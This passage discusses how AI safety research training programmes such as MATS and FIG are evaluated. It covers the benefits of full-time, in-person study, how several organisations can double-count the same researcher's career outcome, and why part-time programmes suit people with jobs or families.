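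Part of the case for full-time programmes is that participants can spend more hours on their work and give it their full attention. One MATS alumnus especially valued two months of thinking about nothing but the work. MATS prefers people to attend in person and allows remote participation only for exceptional candidates. The organisers of the 2020 remote fellowship were pleased with it but still thought meeting in person would have been better for culture and networking.

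The other objection, raised by a reader in a comment on Impact Academy's report, is that a careers adviser, a training programme and an employer can each count the same researcher as their own achievement, which makes every estimate of cost per career too favourable. Impact Academy replied that its scores already allow for this by crediting the course with only part of each change. The problem is worse for a short programme near the start of a career. A fellow who spends 96 hours with FIG, then ten weeks at MATS, then gets a job at a laboratory will appear in all three organisations' totals, and FIG's contribution will usually be the hardest to establish.

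For someone with a job and a family, though, the alternative to FIG's 96 hours is often no research at all. A part-time programme may also be especially valuable to people who discover that they dislike research and go back to what they were doing, because they can find this out without resigning from their jobs. They still count as failures under any measure based on who stays in the field.
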